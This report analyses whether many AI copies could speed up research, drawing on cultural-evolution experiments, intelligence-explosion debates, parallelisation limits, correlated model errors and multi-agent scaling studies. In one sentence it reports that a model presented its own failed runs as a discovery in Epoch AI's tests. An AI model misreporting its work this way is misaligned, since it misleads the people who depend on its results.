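Laboratory experiments have given mixed results on whether having more people to copy helps learners. In one that began with a generation of experts, skill declined faster when each learner had fewer people to copy. But Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, in which 543 students made paper planes. Some worked in chains of eight generations, where each student studied one, two or four planes from the generation before. Flights lengthened by 1.21 metres over the chain when students saw one plane, but did not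 clearly improve when they saw two or four. Students copied less accurately when they had more planes to study, possibly because they could not remember them all. A larger group may therefore help only if its members can pick out the best ideas and absorb them.

### Could a single mind outrun civilisation?

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet used the importance of culture to argue against an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI designs ever better AI. He said that intelligence can't be separated from a body and surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. In a passage that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet called an individual human "pretty much useless on its own". He argued that most of our ability comes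 from what civilisation has accumulated, so a single superior brain would not outperform billions of people with their tools and institutions.

Crivello objects that individuals drive progress. But 22 light bulbs preceded those of Edison and Swan, which suggests that most individuals are replaceable, since someone else would probably have made the same advance soon after.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that children raised in isolation are weak evidence of how much intelligence is stored in society. The brain's visual area also fails to develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Children have always grown up with light and other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. An engineer might still be able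 to build such a mind, just as engineers build cars although no animal has evolved wheels.

Yudkowsky's other example was Go. Human players learn from stronger players and from centuries of recorded games, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all after three days of playing against itself. Humanity had no outside teacher either. In Yudkowsky's view, civilisation taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", so a machine might do the same.

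This reply shows that a machine could in principle build up its own culture, but not that it would do so quickly. Humanity took about 2 trillion person-years to build its culture, and most of its discoveries depended on evidence from the physical world, which is harder to generate than another game of Go. However, today's models learn from human text, so they start with much of the inheritance that Chollet thought an isolated mind would lack.

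Another example in the MIRI reply supports both sides. A person in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Yudkowsky uses this to show how a more capable mind could find solutions that we would not recognise. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as we do, and the difference came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge. The example also shows how much human-level minds can achieve without becoming cleverer, if they have enough time to build on one another's work.

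Chollet's argument also applies less to a million copies than to one superior mind, because copies that divide work and share results are a kind of society. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, separate from improving individual systems.

### How little of their thinking people share

People can pass on only a tiny part of what their brains compute. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, measures this with a ratio called the embodiment factor:

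embodiment factor = computing power / rate of communication

A desktop computer that performs 10^10 FLOP/s and sends a billion bits per second does about 10 operations for every bit it sends. A person can talk or read at no more than about 60 bits per second. Using an estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain, Lawrence calculates that a human does around 10^16 operations per bit. With the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure is still about 17 trillion.

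If everyone alive communicated at full speed, they would exchange about 5 × 10^11 bits per second, which is the capacity of about 500 gigabit internet connections. Humanity is therefore very unlike a single computer running at 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Billions of people separately work out how to cross a road or cheer up a friend, and most of that thinking never helps anybody else.

The number of bits understates how much people can convey, though, because they can choose what to communicate and rely on what the listener already knows. Lawrence describes a man who comes home to find his partner sitting in silence after her mother's death. He goes to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realises that he knows. Scientific results can also be very short, as Kepler's was after five years of work on Mars, but scientists seldom write up the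 failed attempts behind them.

### What copies of one model can share

AI agents can share far more of their work than people can, because a model writes out much of its reasoning as text that other copies can read. Agents can also record every failed attempt with almost no extra effort.

However, reading everything soon becomes impossible. Suppose a million copies of Kimi K2.6 each write a million tokens a day and read everything the others write. The reading alone would take about 6 × 10^28 FLOP a day, roughly 18 times what all the AI chips running at the end of 2026 could do in a day at their rated speed. The copies would need summaries, specialists and a way to decide what to read, much as people do. Retraining the model every night on the day's text would take about 1/330,000 as much computation, because one training run would serve all the copies.

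In Henrich's model, perfect copying reduces both the average loss of skill in copying (α) and the variation between learners (β) to zero. Average skill then never falls, so an AI population could shrink to a single stored file without losing any skill. But copying alone would never improve skill either. Improvements would have to come from copies doing different work, from deliberate experiments or from the randomness in what models write.

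A million identical copies may also count as far fewer than a million minds. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that a population can behave like a much smaller one when many people learn from the same source. Copies of a model all have the same training, so setting N to a million in the equation would overstate their advantage.

Operators could create some of the missing variety by keeping groups of copies apart. *Greater than the sum of its parts* describes a model in which populations that have developed separately produce additional inventions when they meet and combine what they know. An operator could divide a million copies into a hundred groups, train each on different problems and let them exchange results a month later. Constant contact would make this less effective, since Muthukrishna and Henrich note that too much connection can reduce variety. But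 a copy can keep descriptions of dozens of designs in its context, so it might avoid the memory problem that seems to have affected the students with paper planes.

### Do AI systems build on their own discoveries?

AlphaGo Zero accumulated knowledge without people, because each improved version played games that later versions learned from. An error in its judgement eventually made it lose games, and training could then correct the error.

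AI systems have started to produce results in bulk in more open fields. Genewein and colleagues mention tournaments in which AI agents propose competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A tournament selects the better ideas, as learners do when they copy the best person in a group. Later copies of an AI can safely build on a checked proof without repeating the work.

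Producing many results at once is different from accumulating knowledge over generations. A good test would give each generation of agents the notes and programs of the one before, then compare the last generation with agents that used the same total computation but inherited nothing. In the paper-plane experiment, students who each made eight planes alone improved about as much as the chains in which each student saw one earlier plane. Without the students who worked alone, the chains' improvement would have looked like clear evidence for the benefits of culture. The comparison was uneven, though, because each student in a chain made only one plane.

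Accumulation also requires some way to remove mistakes. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by controlling how people gather and judge information. Scientists, for instance, repeat one another's experiments and criticise one another's papers. Copies of an AI model would need similar checks, especially where no computer can verify the answer. When GPT-6 Astra reported its own failed runs as a discovery in Epoch AI's tests, human graders caught the error. If a thousand other copies had built on the report, they could have produced a large amount of further work before anyone noticed.

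## How much does research speed up when more minds work at once?

A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and materials can at least double output by making everything twice. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice the progress. If two laboratories discover the same drug, the second discovery is worth almost nothing, because everyone could already use the first. Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, makes this argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Twice as many researchers speed up progress only if they can do different things at the same time and then combine their results.

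### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Some work resists division because each step needs the result of the one before. A chemist can't test a compound before making it. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to predict how much extra processors will help with such work. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, and N workers can split the rest perfectly:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

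*Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (Kale, 2019) gives the example of a program that is 99% divisible, which runs only 50 times faster on 100 processors than on one. Research projects can work the same way. Suppose a project would take one person 100 months. If 99 months of that work can be divided among more people, but the remaining month's steps must be done in order, a hundred people would finish in about two months, a thousand in about five weeks, and a million in just over a month.

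Better organisation can't always remove the need to do steps in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) lists problems that are sequential by nature, such as predicting the later states of a cellular automaton, a grid where each cell's next state depends on the current states of its neighbours. For some of these grids, nobody knows how to find the thousandth pattern without working through the 999 before it.

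Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions Gustafson's law as a counterpoint: extra workers can take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A hundred translators can translate a hundred poems at once, even though they can't translate one short poem a hundred times faster. A civilisation works on millions of problems at once, so sequential steps limit it less than they limit a single project. They still slow it down when progress in one field depends on an earlier advance in another, as biology depended on good microscopes.

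Larger groups also need more coordination. Under Brooks's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* also applies to AI, the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form 499,500. Managers avoid most of these conversations by dividing people into small teams, but then one team may spend a year on something that another has already tried.

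### The research equation

Economists usually combine these effects with a separate one, which is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out:

growth rate of technology = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines the parallelisation penalty, the shortfall when twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. If λ is 1, there is no penalty. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

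The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they find that the number of researchers has risen sharply while their productivity has fallen. In the chip industry, productivity fell eighteen-fold, the figure Thorstad cites against Solomonoff's equation. To keep chip density doubling at the usual pace despite this fall, the industry had to increase its research effort by nearly 7% a year, doubling that effort about every ten years.

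These figures don't determine the two exponents separately. Chip makers may have needed more people because the problems got harder, or because larger teams duplicated more work. If chip density doubled every two years throughout, the equation fits the record whenever β is about a fifth of λ. For example, a λ of 1 with a β of 0.19 fits as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.10. But the two pairs give very different predictions for a sudden jump in the number of researchers, which human-level AI would bring.

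The table shows the effect of making the group a thousand times larger. The last column gives the time the larger group would need to match a century of the original group's progress. This time doesn't depend on β, because both groups have to make the same discoveries.

| λ | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers | Time for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000× | 5 weeks |
| 0.75 | 178× | 7 months |
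| 0.5 | 32× | 3 years |
| 0.25 | 5.6× | 18 years |

A thousand times today's research workforce would be about 12 billion human-equivalents. Li and Bye estimated that the most capable models, running on all the AI chips shipped by the end of 2027, would amount to far fewer, between 140 and 700 million full-time workers. If all of them could do a researcher's job, there would be 12 to 58 times as many of them as human researchers. At a λ of 0.5, that workforce would make progress three to eight times as fast as today's.

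### A thousand times more or a thousand times faster

Faster copies avoid the parallelisation penalty. If the same number of researchers think a thousand times faster, they go through the same steps and meetings in a thousandth of the time. Progress is a thousand times faster whatever the value of λ, as long as everything they wait for speeds up too. At a λ of 0.5, this is 32 times the gain from having a thousand times more copies. No current model is that fast. The quickest services write at most about 240 times as fast as humans think.

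An operator can therefore gain by giving up copies for speed. Under the rule from *What will GPT 2030 look like*, running copies k² times faster means having k³ times fewer of them, so progress changes by a factor of:

k² × (1/k³)^λ = k^(2 − 3λ)

This is greater than 1 whenever λ is below two-thirds. With k at 5 and λ at 0.5, there would be 1/125 as many copies, each running 25 times faster. Research would progress 2.2 times as fast, even though the copies together would do only a fifth as much thinking. With λ at 0.75, the same change would slow progress by a third. The best way to use a data centre for research therefore depends on λ, which nobody has measured well.

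### Trammell's ceiling

Even with a low λ, the standard equation implies that technology could advance at any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

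Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Effective research equals either the research effort available or the amount that people currently know how to use at once, whichever is smaller. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing research, doing it in parallel and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, also raise it. Trammell thinks that this technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, so a shortage of researchers mattered more. If AI multiplied the number of researchers very quickly, the ceiling could become the main limit.

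This affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. In such models, the loop accelerates if algorithm quality has historically grown faster than the research effort behind it. Trammell agrees that this is necessary but argues that it isn't sufficient, because the ceiling also has to rise fast enough.

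If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the explosion happens as the standard models predict. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

To see how much the cases differ, suppose that each time the total amount of useful research doubles, better algorithms let the same chips run four times as many AI researchers. Also suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that the ceiling starts at the number of researchers then at work.

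| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of research | Length of the first three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold or more | 12, 6 and 3 months | 2 years |
| Threefold | 12, 8 and 5.3 months | 2.9 years |
| Twofold | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |

With a fourfold or threefold rise, the equations give infinite research after two or three years, so they must break down before then. In the bottom row, the chips could run a million times as many researchers after ten doublings, but only a thousand times as many could usefully work together.

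Even with unlimited chips, the ceiling would remain, because researchers could not run every possible experiment at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, which has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

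Trammell also gives reasons why the ceiling might limit AI researchers less than people. Copies can share knowledge and experience easily, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Unlike human researchers, copies would presumably not leave to found rival companies, and each copy's judgement about which research to pursue could improve much faster than a person's. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for it is incomplete, especially as a guide to timing.

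The argument shows that there must be a ceiling at any given moment, but not how high it is. If current methods could already coordinate a hundred million copies, the ceiling would hardly matter for years. Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and comparing their progress over a fixed period.

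### When every copy makes the same mistake

A group of researchers who think alike may be no better at a hard question than one of them. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it for decades. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this loss with a formula from survey statistics:

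effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two agents' answers. If ρ is 0, every agent counts in full. If ρ is 0.1, the effective number of agents cannot exceed ten, so a million agents provide no more evidence than ten independent ones.

AI models' errors are much more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. With a correlation of 0.77, any number of models combined is equivalent to at most about 1.3 independent models, whereas a crowd of people with a correlation of 0.2 can be equivalent to up to five independent people. The three models came from different companies, and copies of a single model are likely to make even more similar errors.

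Voting doesn't remove the errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

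Discussion can make agents even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna asked groups of 1 to 30 copies of small models to answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, thirty copies that debated gave no more variety of answers than one copy. On arithmetic problems, thirty copies that only reconsidered their own answers produced the equivalent of about six independent answers, while thirty that debated produced the equivalent of fewer than two. Agents often improved after a debate, but they improved nearly as much after reading answers to other questions, so the benefit apparently came from thinking again rather than from their peers' answers.

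The formula applies when many agents answer the same question. A million copies that each translate a different letter still get a million letters translated, even if they all misread the same idiom. Similarity between copies is a bigger problem when they check one another's work or decide what to study next. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents spent days trying to improve a language model and settled on one collection of training text, although they could have explored several.

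Operators can introduce some variety. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested groups of 2 to 16 agents and found that groups with different assigned roles or different underlying models did better than identical agents making the same number of model calls. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, mixing models from three developers was the only change that raised the limit on independent answers. But a mixed group may include weaker models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that mixed teams with a central manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower on a web-search test than teams using only the stronger model.

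Trammell expects developers to eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can retrain a neural network far more freely than anyone can change a brain. For example, one copy might learn from a century of failed physics theories and another only from experimental data.

### Experiments with larger numbers of agents

Kim and colleagues compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team across nine models and six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, allowing each the same total computation. On questions for a junior financial analyst, teams with a central manager averaged 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for single agents. In a team, one agent could study a company's official filings while another read news about it and a third looked at its operations.

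On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although finding the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used up computation they needed for planning. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

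Teams also achieved less per token. By the paper's measure, a single agent had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens, compared with 21.5 for a centrally managed team and 13.6 for a team that combined a manager with direct talk between members. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would take about 157 turns of reasoning on a task that takes one agent seven. The experiment fixed the total computation, so each member of a larger team had less of it. It therefore tested how best to divide a fixed amount of computation and did not test the effect of increasing the total.

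Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, did let the total grow. They ran Meta's research agents on 30 past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, with one chip for each agent. The agents shared a database of programs, and each new attempt started from one or two of the better programs. The table gives the agents' average position among the human entrants, where 100 is first place.

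| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, sharing results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, sharing results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents did much better than one, but eight did no better than four after the first few hours. Eight agents that shared nothing improved quickly, then stopped improving at about the level one agent reached alone. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a curve in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents. Extended far beyond the data, the curve puts a thousand agents working for a day at the 87th percentile, compared with about the 74th for eight agents.

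The largest teams in these recent experiments had 100 agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave 12 difficult tasks, including writing faster code for AI chips and turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, to agents that worked for 12 hours. A computer could score every attempt, so only the best one counted. If N agents work independently and their scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best score is roughly:

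μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so going from 100 agents to a million raises the expected best score by only a little over two standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues also put all the agents in one team, with a shared forum for their findings. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. Over the full 12 tasks, the ten teams averaged 27% better than 100 agents each working alone. On the mathematical proof, the best of the ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the best of the 100 lone agents. Members of a small team could build on one another's discoveries, and keeping the teams separate stopped them all from settling on the same approach.

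The fall in performance from 64 to 100 agents is weak evidence of a general limit, because Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each large size. In the largest teams, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents could easily miss older ones. A better index might have kept the larger team improving, and would be an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

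Some smaller experiments also found a best team size. In *OSC* (2025), a team's success rate rose from 72.3% with two agents to 81.4% with six, then fell to 77.5% with ten. Teams of ten exchanged almost 50% more tokens on average than teams of two. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), increasing the number of agents from 10 to 20 let most models finish more tasks in total, but the efficiency of agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

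A test close to the one Trammell proposes has given mixed results. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents in parallel on four tasks. They beat one agent by 21% on one task but did no better than a single agent at improving the training of a small language model. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working on the same kind of training problem split themselves into separate teams for the model's design, the training schedule and the method of adjusting parameters, and found seven improvements of quite different kinds. Dividing up the problem may therefore matter more than adding agents.

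None of these scores converts directly into a value of λ. Moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th may be far harder than moving from the 50th to the 60th, so there can be real progress even when the curve is flat. The experiments also lasted hours or days, and in most of them the agents worked on a single problem, whereas a million copies could split into teams of ten and work on a hundred thousand problems.

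### Why one agent working longer can fall behind

Two of these experiments seem to contradict the claim that faster minds are better than more minds. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, giving an agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working for 6 hours, at the same cost, gained 5.4 points. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' competitions, eight agents working for 18 hours scored 7.5 points higher than one agent that had used the same 144 hours of chip time. If one mind running twice as fast can do anything that two minds can, a single agent given twice as long should have done at least as well as the pair.

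The likely reason is that agents get stuck in their own earlier ideas. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* found that agents made less progress as their sessions grew longer, even when they could communicate. Periodically clearing their memories let teams start improving again, and on one task a team that did this finished 15% ahead of agents working in parallel. A fast agent could also have its memory cleared periodically, or it could play each team member's role in turn. Speed therefore still has a theoretical advantage, but an operator has to manage the fast agent's memory well to get it.

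### Very large projects

The largest AI projects so far have been unusually easy to divide into parts. In one, AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues also mention an OpenAI project in which AI searched the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for flaws that would let an ordinary user take control of the machine. The AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws and drafted a repair for each.

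Hundreds of agents can search different parts of the kernel at the same time, because a flaw in the code for one device is usually unrelated to a flaw in the code for another. A translation is also easy to divide, because the original program already determines what each part of the new one should do. In both cases, a computer can test much of the work, so errors are less likely to spread between agents. A new program of Bun's size would be harder to divide, because someone has to decide how the parts will fit together before other people or copies can write most of them.

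## What has to wait for experiments and the physical world?

People have learned much of what civilisation knows by observing, building and testing, and these steps don't speed up when someone thinks faster. Finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Mathematics and software need these steps least. A computer can check a mathematical proof within seconds, for example. This helps to explain why AI advanced so quickly in both fields during 2026.

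Suppose a chemist's project takes four years, two spent thinking and two spent running 24 experiments one after another. Each experiment takes a month and depends on the one before. If an AI does all the thinking instantly, the project still takes two years, so it goes only twice as fast. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than the chemist would finish about a week later than that. To go much faster, the AI has to change the experiments. If better planning reduces the number of experiments to six, the project takes six months, an eighth of the original time.

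Many research jobs also include work that can't be done by thinking alone. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* lists 14 tasks of medical scientists from a survey of occupations, and classifies only six as needing abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is in that group. Some of the classifications are debatable, such as counting planning a study of a disease as needing more than reasoning, but other tasks, such as handling toxic samples, clearly do need more.

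### Amodei's five limits

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* also lists five things that would limit what its country of geniuses could do. Some processes in the outside world take a long time, such as growing cells and animals. Data can be scarce, as in particle physics, where theorists depend on data from accelerators. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that greater intelligence hardly improves predictions of them. People impose limits through laws, habits and reluctance to change. The last limit is physical law, which no amount of intelligence can break.

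Amodei still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, because intelligence could gradually find ways around most of these limits. Clinical trials, for example, are often large because the drugs have small effects, which are hard to tell from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. But the trial still has to last long enough for benefits and side effects to appear.

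Limits that people impose can slow progress even in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The regulator's rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. People can also hold up the expansion of AI itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

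### How much time has AI saved in the laboratory?

The largest claimed time saving comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has produced more than 200 million predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work, about 1,500 hours per protein, to match what AlphaFold did in one year. The comparison exaggerates the practical gain, because nobody would have paid for most of those experiments. AlphaFold was also trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and a predicted shape doesn't show whether a drug will help a patient.

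Automated laboratories can speed up some experiments. In 2025, chemists at North Carolina State University described a robotic laboratory that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a continuous flow of chemicals. Earlier versions waited for each reaction to settle before measuring the result, which could take up to an hour. The new one varies the mixture continuously and takes a measurement every half second, so it collects at least ten times as much data in the same time. This method would not work for a disease that develops over five years, because it relies on reactions that are short and can be measured as they happen.

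AI can speed up drug design, but the drugs still have to be tested on animals and people. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung disease, and chose the candidate in early 2021. Researchers published the results of a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks in 2025. Designing the drug instantly would have saved about 18 months, but the tests took longer than that, and a trial of 71 people is too small to settle whether a drug works.

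### Building takes longer than copying

An operator can start another copy of a model in minutes if there are chips to run it, but making and powering more chips requires factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the usual lead time for a power plant or high-technology factory at one to three years, excluding permit delays, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months.

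If robots replaced human builders and factory workers, factories could help to build more factories. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are used for this. The stock then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about sixteenfold in a decade. Faster growth is physically possible, since a population of fruit flies can double its mass in less than a week, but the need for planning permission could slow the building of factories.

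### Why AI research needs chips as well as researchers

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new AI training method works without training a model with it, which takes chips. So even AI research, which seems well suited to rapid automation because it is done entirely on computers, has to wait for experiments. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only 10% into the final training of its products.

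Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace at which AI software improves, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking that human and AI researchers do. All three equal 1 today. α sets how much computing power matters at the start, and Davidson assumes it is 0.5. ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, which is how well one input can replace the other.

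If ρ is negative, a fixed supply of chips limits the pace of progress. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the pace approaches α^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2 and α at 0.5, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. The table gives the speed-up for different amounts of thinking when the number of chips stays the same.

| ρ | 100 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
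|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10× | 32× | no limit |
| −0.1 | 7.7× | 18× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

The ceiling depends heavily on α, which Davidson treats as less important than ρ. If companies divide their money sensibly, α should equal the share of research spending that goes to computing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8 when ρ is −0.2. A share of 45% would raise it to 54.

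### Would the ceiling stop progress early?

Epoch AI expects the need for experiments to limit how far AI can speed up its own research. In American manufacturing, economists have estimated ρ, which measures how easily labour and machinery can replace each other, at about −0.4. If ρ were similar for AI research, a runaway improvement in software would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold. Epoch AI also points out that software has improved fastest in AI, where computing power for experiments has grown fastest, which suggests that the experiments matter. And researchers have automated much of their programming and laboratory work without any explosion in discoveries. Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

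Davidson doubts that studies of factories are a good guide. They typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to machinery changed by about a factor of two, while a million AI researchers could change it by several orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Reorganising takes people years, but fast AI systems might do it in weeks. The studies also measure only the effect of having more workers, and not the effect of having cleverer ones.

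Davidson's most important objection is that researchers need computing power only as a means of running experiments. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of these. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade, so companies have been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving.

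That is good evidence against a strict limit from large experiments, but small ones can still mislead. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says a key crux is whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an analysis which found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that such improvements create a need for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the difference, which is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year, and might find different ones if the supply stopped growing.

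Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and argues that where it falls in this range matters little until the amount of thinking has grown by several orders of magnitude. By his formula, though, the two ends of the range already give results that differ threefold when there is 1,000 times as much thinking. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that a year of software improvements could have the same effect as 100,000 times as much training computation, with no new hardware.

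### What data from AI companies show

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how well researchers and computing substitute for each other, using figures for wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies respond by buying far more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

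The estimated elasticity depended entirely on what counted as an input. With raw computing power as the input, it was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and no ceiling. With the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, it was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. So the data are consistent with either side of the argument between Davidson and the sceptics.

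The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on experiments, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The later estimate for OpenAI implies nine times as much, although the two figures may define training differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio never changed, but if it did, the second result could be invalid. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

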